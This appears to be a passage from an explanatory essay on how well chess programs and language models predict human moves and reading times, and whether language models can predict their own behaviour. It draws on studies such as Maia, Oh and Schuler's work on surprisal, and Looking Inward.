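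Many of the highest-rated accounts on Lichess belong to computers, which could distort such a study because a chess program would be good at predicting other chess programs. Carlson removed accounts that the site had labelled as programs or flagged for breaking its rules, but others may have escaped detection. The removed accounts had made up at least 76% of the data for players above 3000. The Go results are less vulnerable to this problem. Strong Go programs did not exist in 2014 and 2015, so professionals could not have learned their moves from them, and search improved predictions of those professionals' moves about as much as it did for professionals in 2025.

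Carlson interprets the improvement as the part of expert play that depends on calculation rather than on recognising a good move at sight. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the predictor has to calculate as people do. Stockfish examines vastly more positions than a grandmaster can. When Carlson replaced it with a version of Leela, which searches in a very different way, the improvement was almost the same for players rated between 2800 and 3000. The predictions apparently benefited from the results of sound calculation, however the program reached them. Similarly, if Nichols can add, Stich can use a calculator to predict the answer Nichols will give to a sum.

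### Predicting the mistakes of weaker players

Calculating the correct answer is less useful for predicting someone who often gets it wrong. One might therefore expect a weak chess program to predict learners better than a strong one does. Chess sites already offer weakened versions of Stockfish, which look fewer moves ahead so that ordinary players have a chance of winning.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 of these versions and found the opposite. At almost every level of human skill, the strongest versions predicted people's moves best, even though they played far better than those people. The version that looked one move ahead did better than the one that looked five ahead, but worse than the one that looked fifteen ahead.

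A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner finds the best move in 40% of positions and otherwise makes one of five equally likely mistakes. A perfect program always plays the best move, so it matches the learner 40% of the time. Now suppose a weakened program also finds the best move in 40% of positions, but independently of whether the learner does. Both play the best move in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of positions. Both make a mistake in 36%, but they make the same mistake in only a fifth of those, or about 7% of all positions. The weakened program therefore matches the learner only 23% of the time, although the two are equally good at chess.

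To predict a learner's mistakes, a program has to make the same mistakes in the same positions or have information about them. Maia learned about them from games, and it predicted moves better than Leela at almost every level of move quality, including serious blunders. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that reduces the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained it on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and it did significantly better than simpler methods.

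A network that predicts learners' moves well may still not play like a learner. Jacob and colleagues point out that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they learned from. Learners go wrong in many ways, so the most common move in a position is often a good one, and a network that always chooses it makes fewer mistakes than any individual learner.

A program needs information about the particular player to predict those individual mistakes. Carlson gave each player a short list of numbers summarising how their choices differed from those of similarly rated players. These numbers reduced the penalty by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Weaker players choose from a wider range of moves, so there is more to learn about each of them. For new players, the numbers began to help after about 60 moves, or roughly two games.

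The errors in these studies come from using a strong player's choices to predict what a weaker one will do. The studies do not suggest that ability itself makes a network worse at predicting weaker people. Monroe and colleagues trained a network on human games, and it predicted people's moves, including those of weaker players, better than any earlier program. The same network design made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger when they trained it on Leela's games against itself.

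### Language models and human readers

Greater skill can make language models worse at predicting how people read, although it didn't make Stockfish worse at predicting people in chess. People read a word faster when they expect it, so psychologists use a network's *surprisal* for each word to predict how long people will spend on it. Surprisal is the same logarithmic penalty that the network receives in training. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If the network's probabilities roughly match readers' expectations, readers should slow down at words with high surprisal.

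Until about 2022, studies had found that networks that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 newer networks from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion adjustable numbers. Within each family, larger networks predicted the text better and the reading times worse. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read stories by pressing a key to see each word, and the other from the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials.

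The larger networks' predictions were particularly wrong for names, which people read more slowly than predicted. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* gives the example of a sentence that names the city where Elvis Presley was born. A large network gives "Tupelo" a high probability because it has learned this fact, but many readers don't know it and slow down. This resembles the curse of knowledge, in which people assume that others know what they know.

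Larger networks have usually also trained on more text, so either their size or their training could explain why they predict reading times worse. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the two separately. Most networks of a modern size predicted reading times best after training on about two billion words and word fragments, and got worse with further training. They concluded that the amount of training text was mainly responsible, although networks that were too small also did badly. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while the language model Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words and fragments.

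These experiments control better than the game studies for how much information the predictor has about its target. None of the networks was trained on reading times, and the researchers used the same human data to estimate how strongly each network's surprisal affects reading speed. A network with less training therefore had no extra information about the readers, and it apparently predicted them better because its expectations were closer to theirs.

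Apart from differences in knowledge, networks also remember the text in front of them much better than people do. When a text repeats a passage, large networks give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people cannot predict them nearly as well. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* reviews several studies in which researchers made networks attend more to recent words, or showed them only the last few. This generally improved the networks' predictions of reading times, though at least one study had a conflicting result. These experiments come close to testing the resemblance requirement directly, because researchers gave networks a human limitation and checked whether the networks then predicted people better.

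The network's memory may also explain why it handles sentences such as "The old man the boat" more easily than people do. Most readers take "man" for a noun and have to start again when they reach the second "the". Networks show only mild surprise there, perhaps because they keep several interpretations open at once. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests this hypothesis by comparing a model that has to commit to the wrong interpretation with one that keeps many in parallel.

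A model can predict reading times better without resembling readers more closely. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best predictors behave like *n-gram models*, which estimate the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occur. People use much more context, and can expect a word because of something they read several sentences earlier. An n-gram model may predict reading times well because it captures people's tendency to read common words quickly, even if it has little else in common with a reader.

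Researchers are still working out the cause of the pattern. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the possibility that the networks had seen the test passages during training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same pattern in brain scans, so it isn't limited to reading times. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese readers, raises the possibility that the pattern depends on the kind of text. If so, a network that is a good model of people reading news could be a poor model of people reading novels.

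A network also predicts a particular reader best when it knows about as much as that reader does. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, training networks on some biology and physics textbooks helped them predict how people with expertise in those subjects read, but training them on too many made their predictions worse.

### Networks that predict themselves

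A network resembles itself more closely than any other network does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this fact to compare a language model's predictions of itself with another model's predictions of it. They trained the first model on records of its own behaviour to predict how it would respond to a given prompt, for example what the second character of its answer would be. They trained the second model on the same records to predict the first model's responses. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did.

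They then trained the first model further to change its behaviour, and its predictions about itself tended to change as well. One would expect this from simulation. If a model predicts itself by working out its answer without writing it down, anything that changes its answers should also change its predictions. However, the method worked only for simple questions. The models did not predict themselves better on more complex tasks, such as those that required a long answer.

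The two models may also have learned different things from the same records. Each network tends to extend a pattern to new cases in its own way, so a model that learns to predict itself may be right just because its predictions follow the same tendencies as its behaviour. Resemblance would still help in that case, but the model would not need to consult its own decision process.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) ran a stricter test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 models questions about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to words and sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The researchers concluded that the models had no special access to their own knowledge.

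This doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves and asked about different kinds of behaviour. It also counts less against simulation than against introspection, because the resemblance requirement doesn't require the predictor to be the target itself. A nearly identical model should predict the target nearly as well as the target predicts itself.
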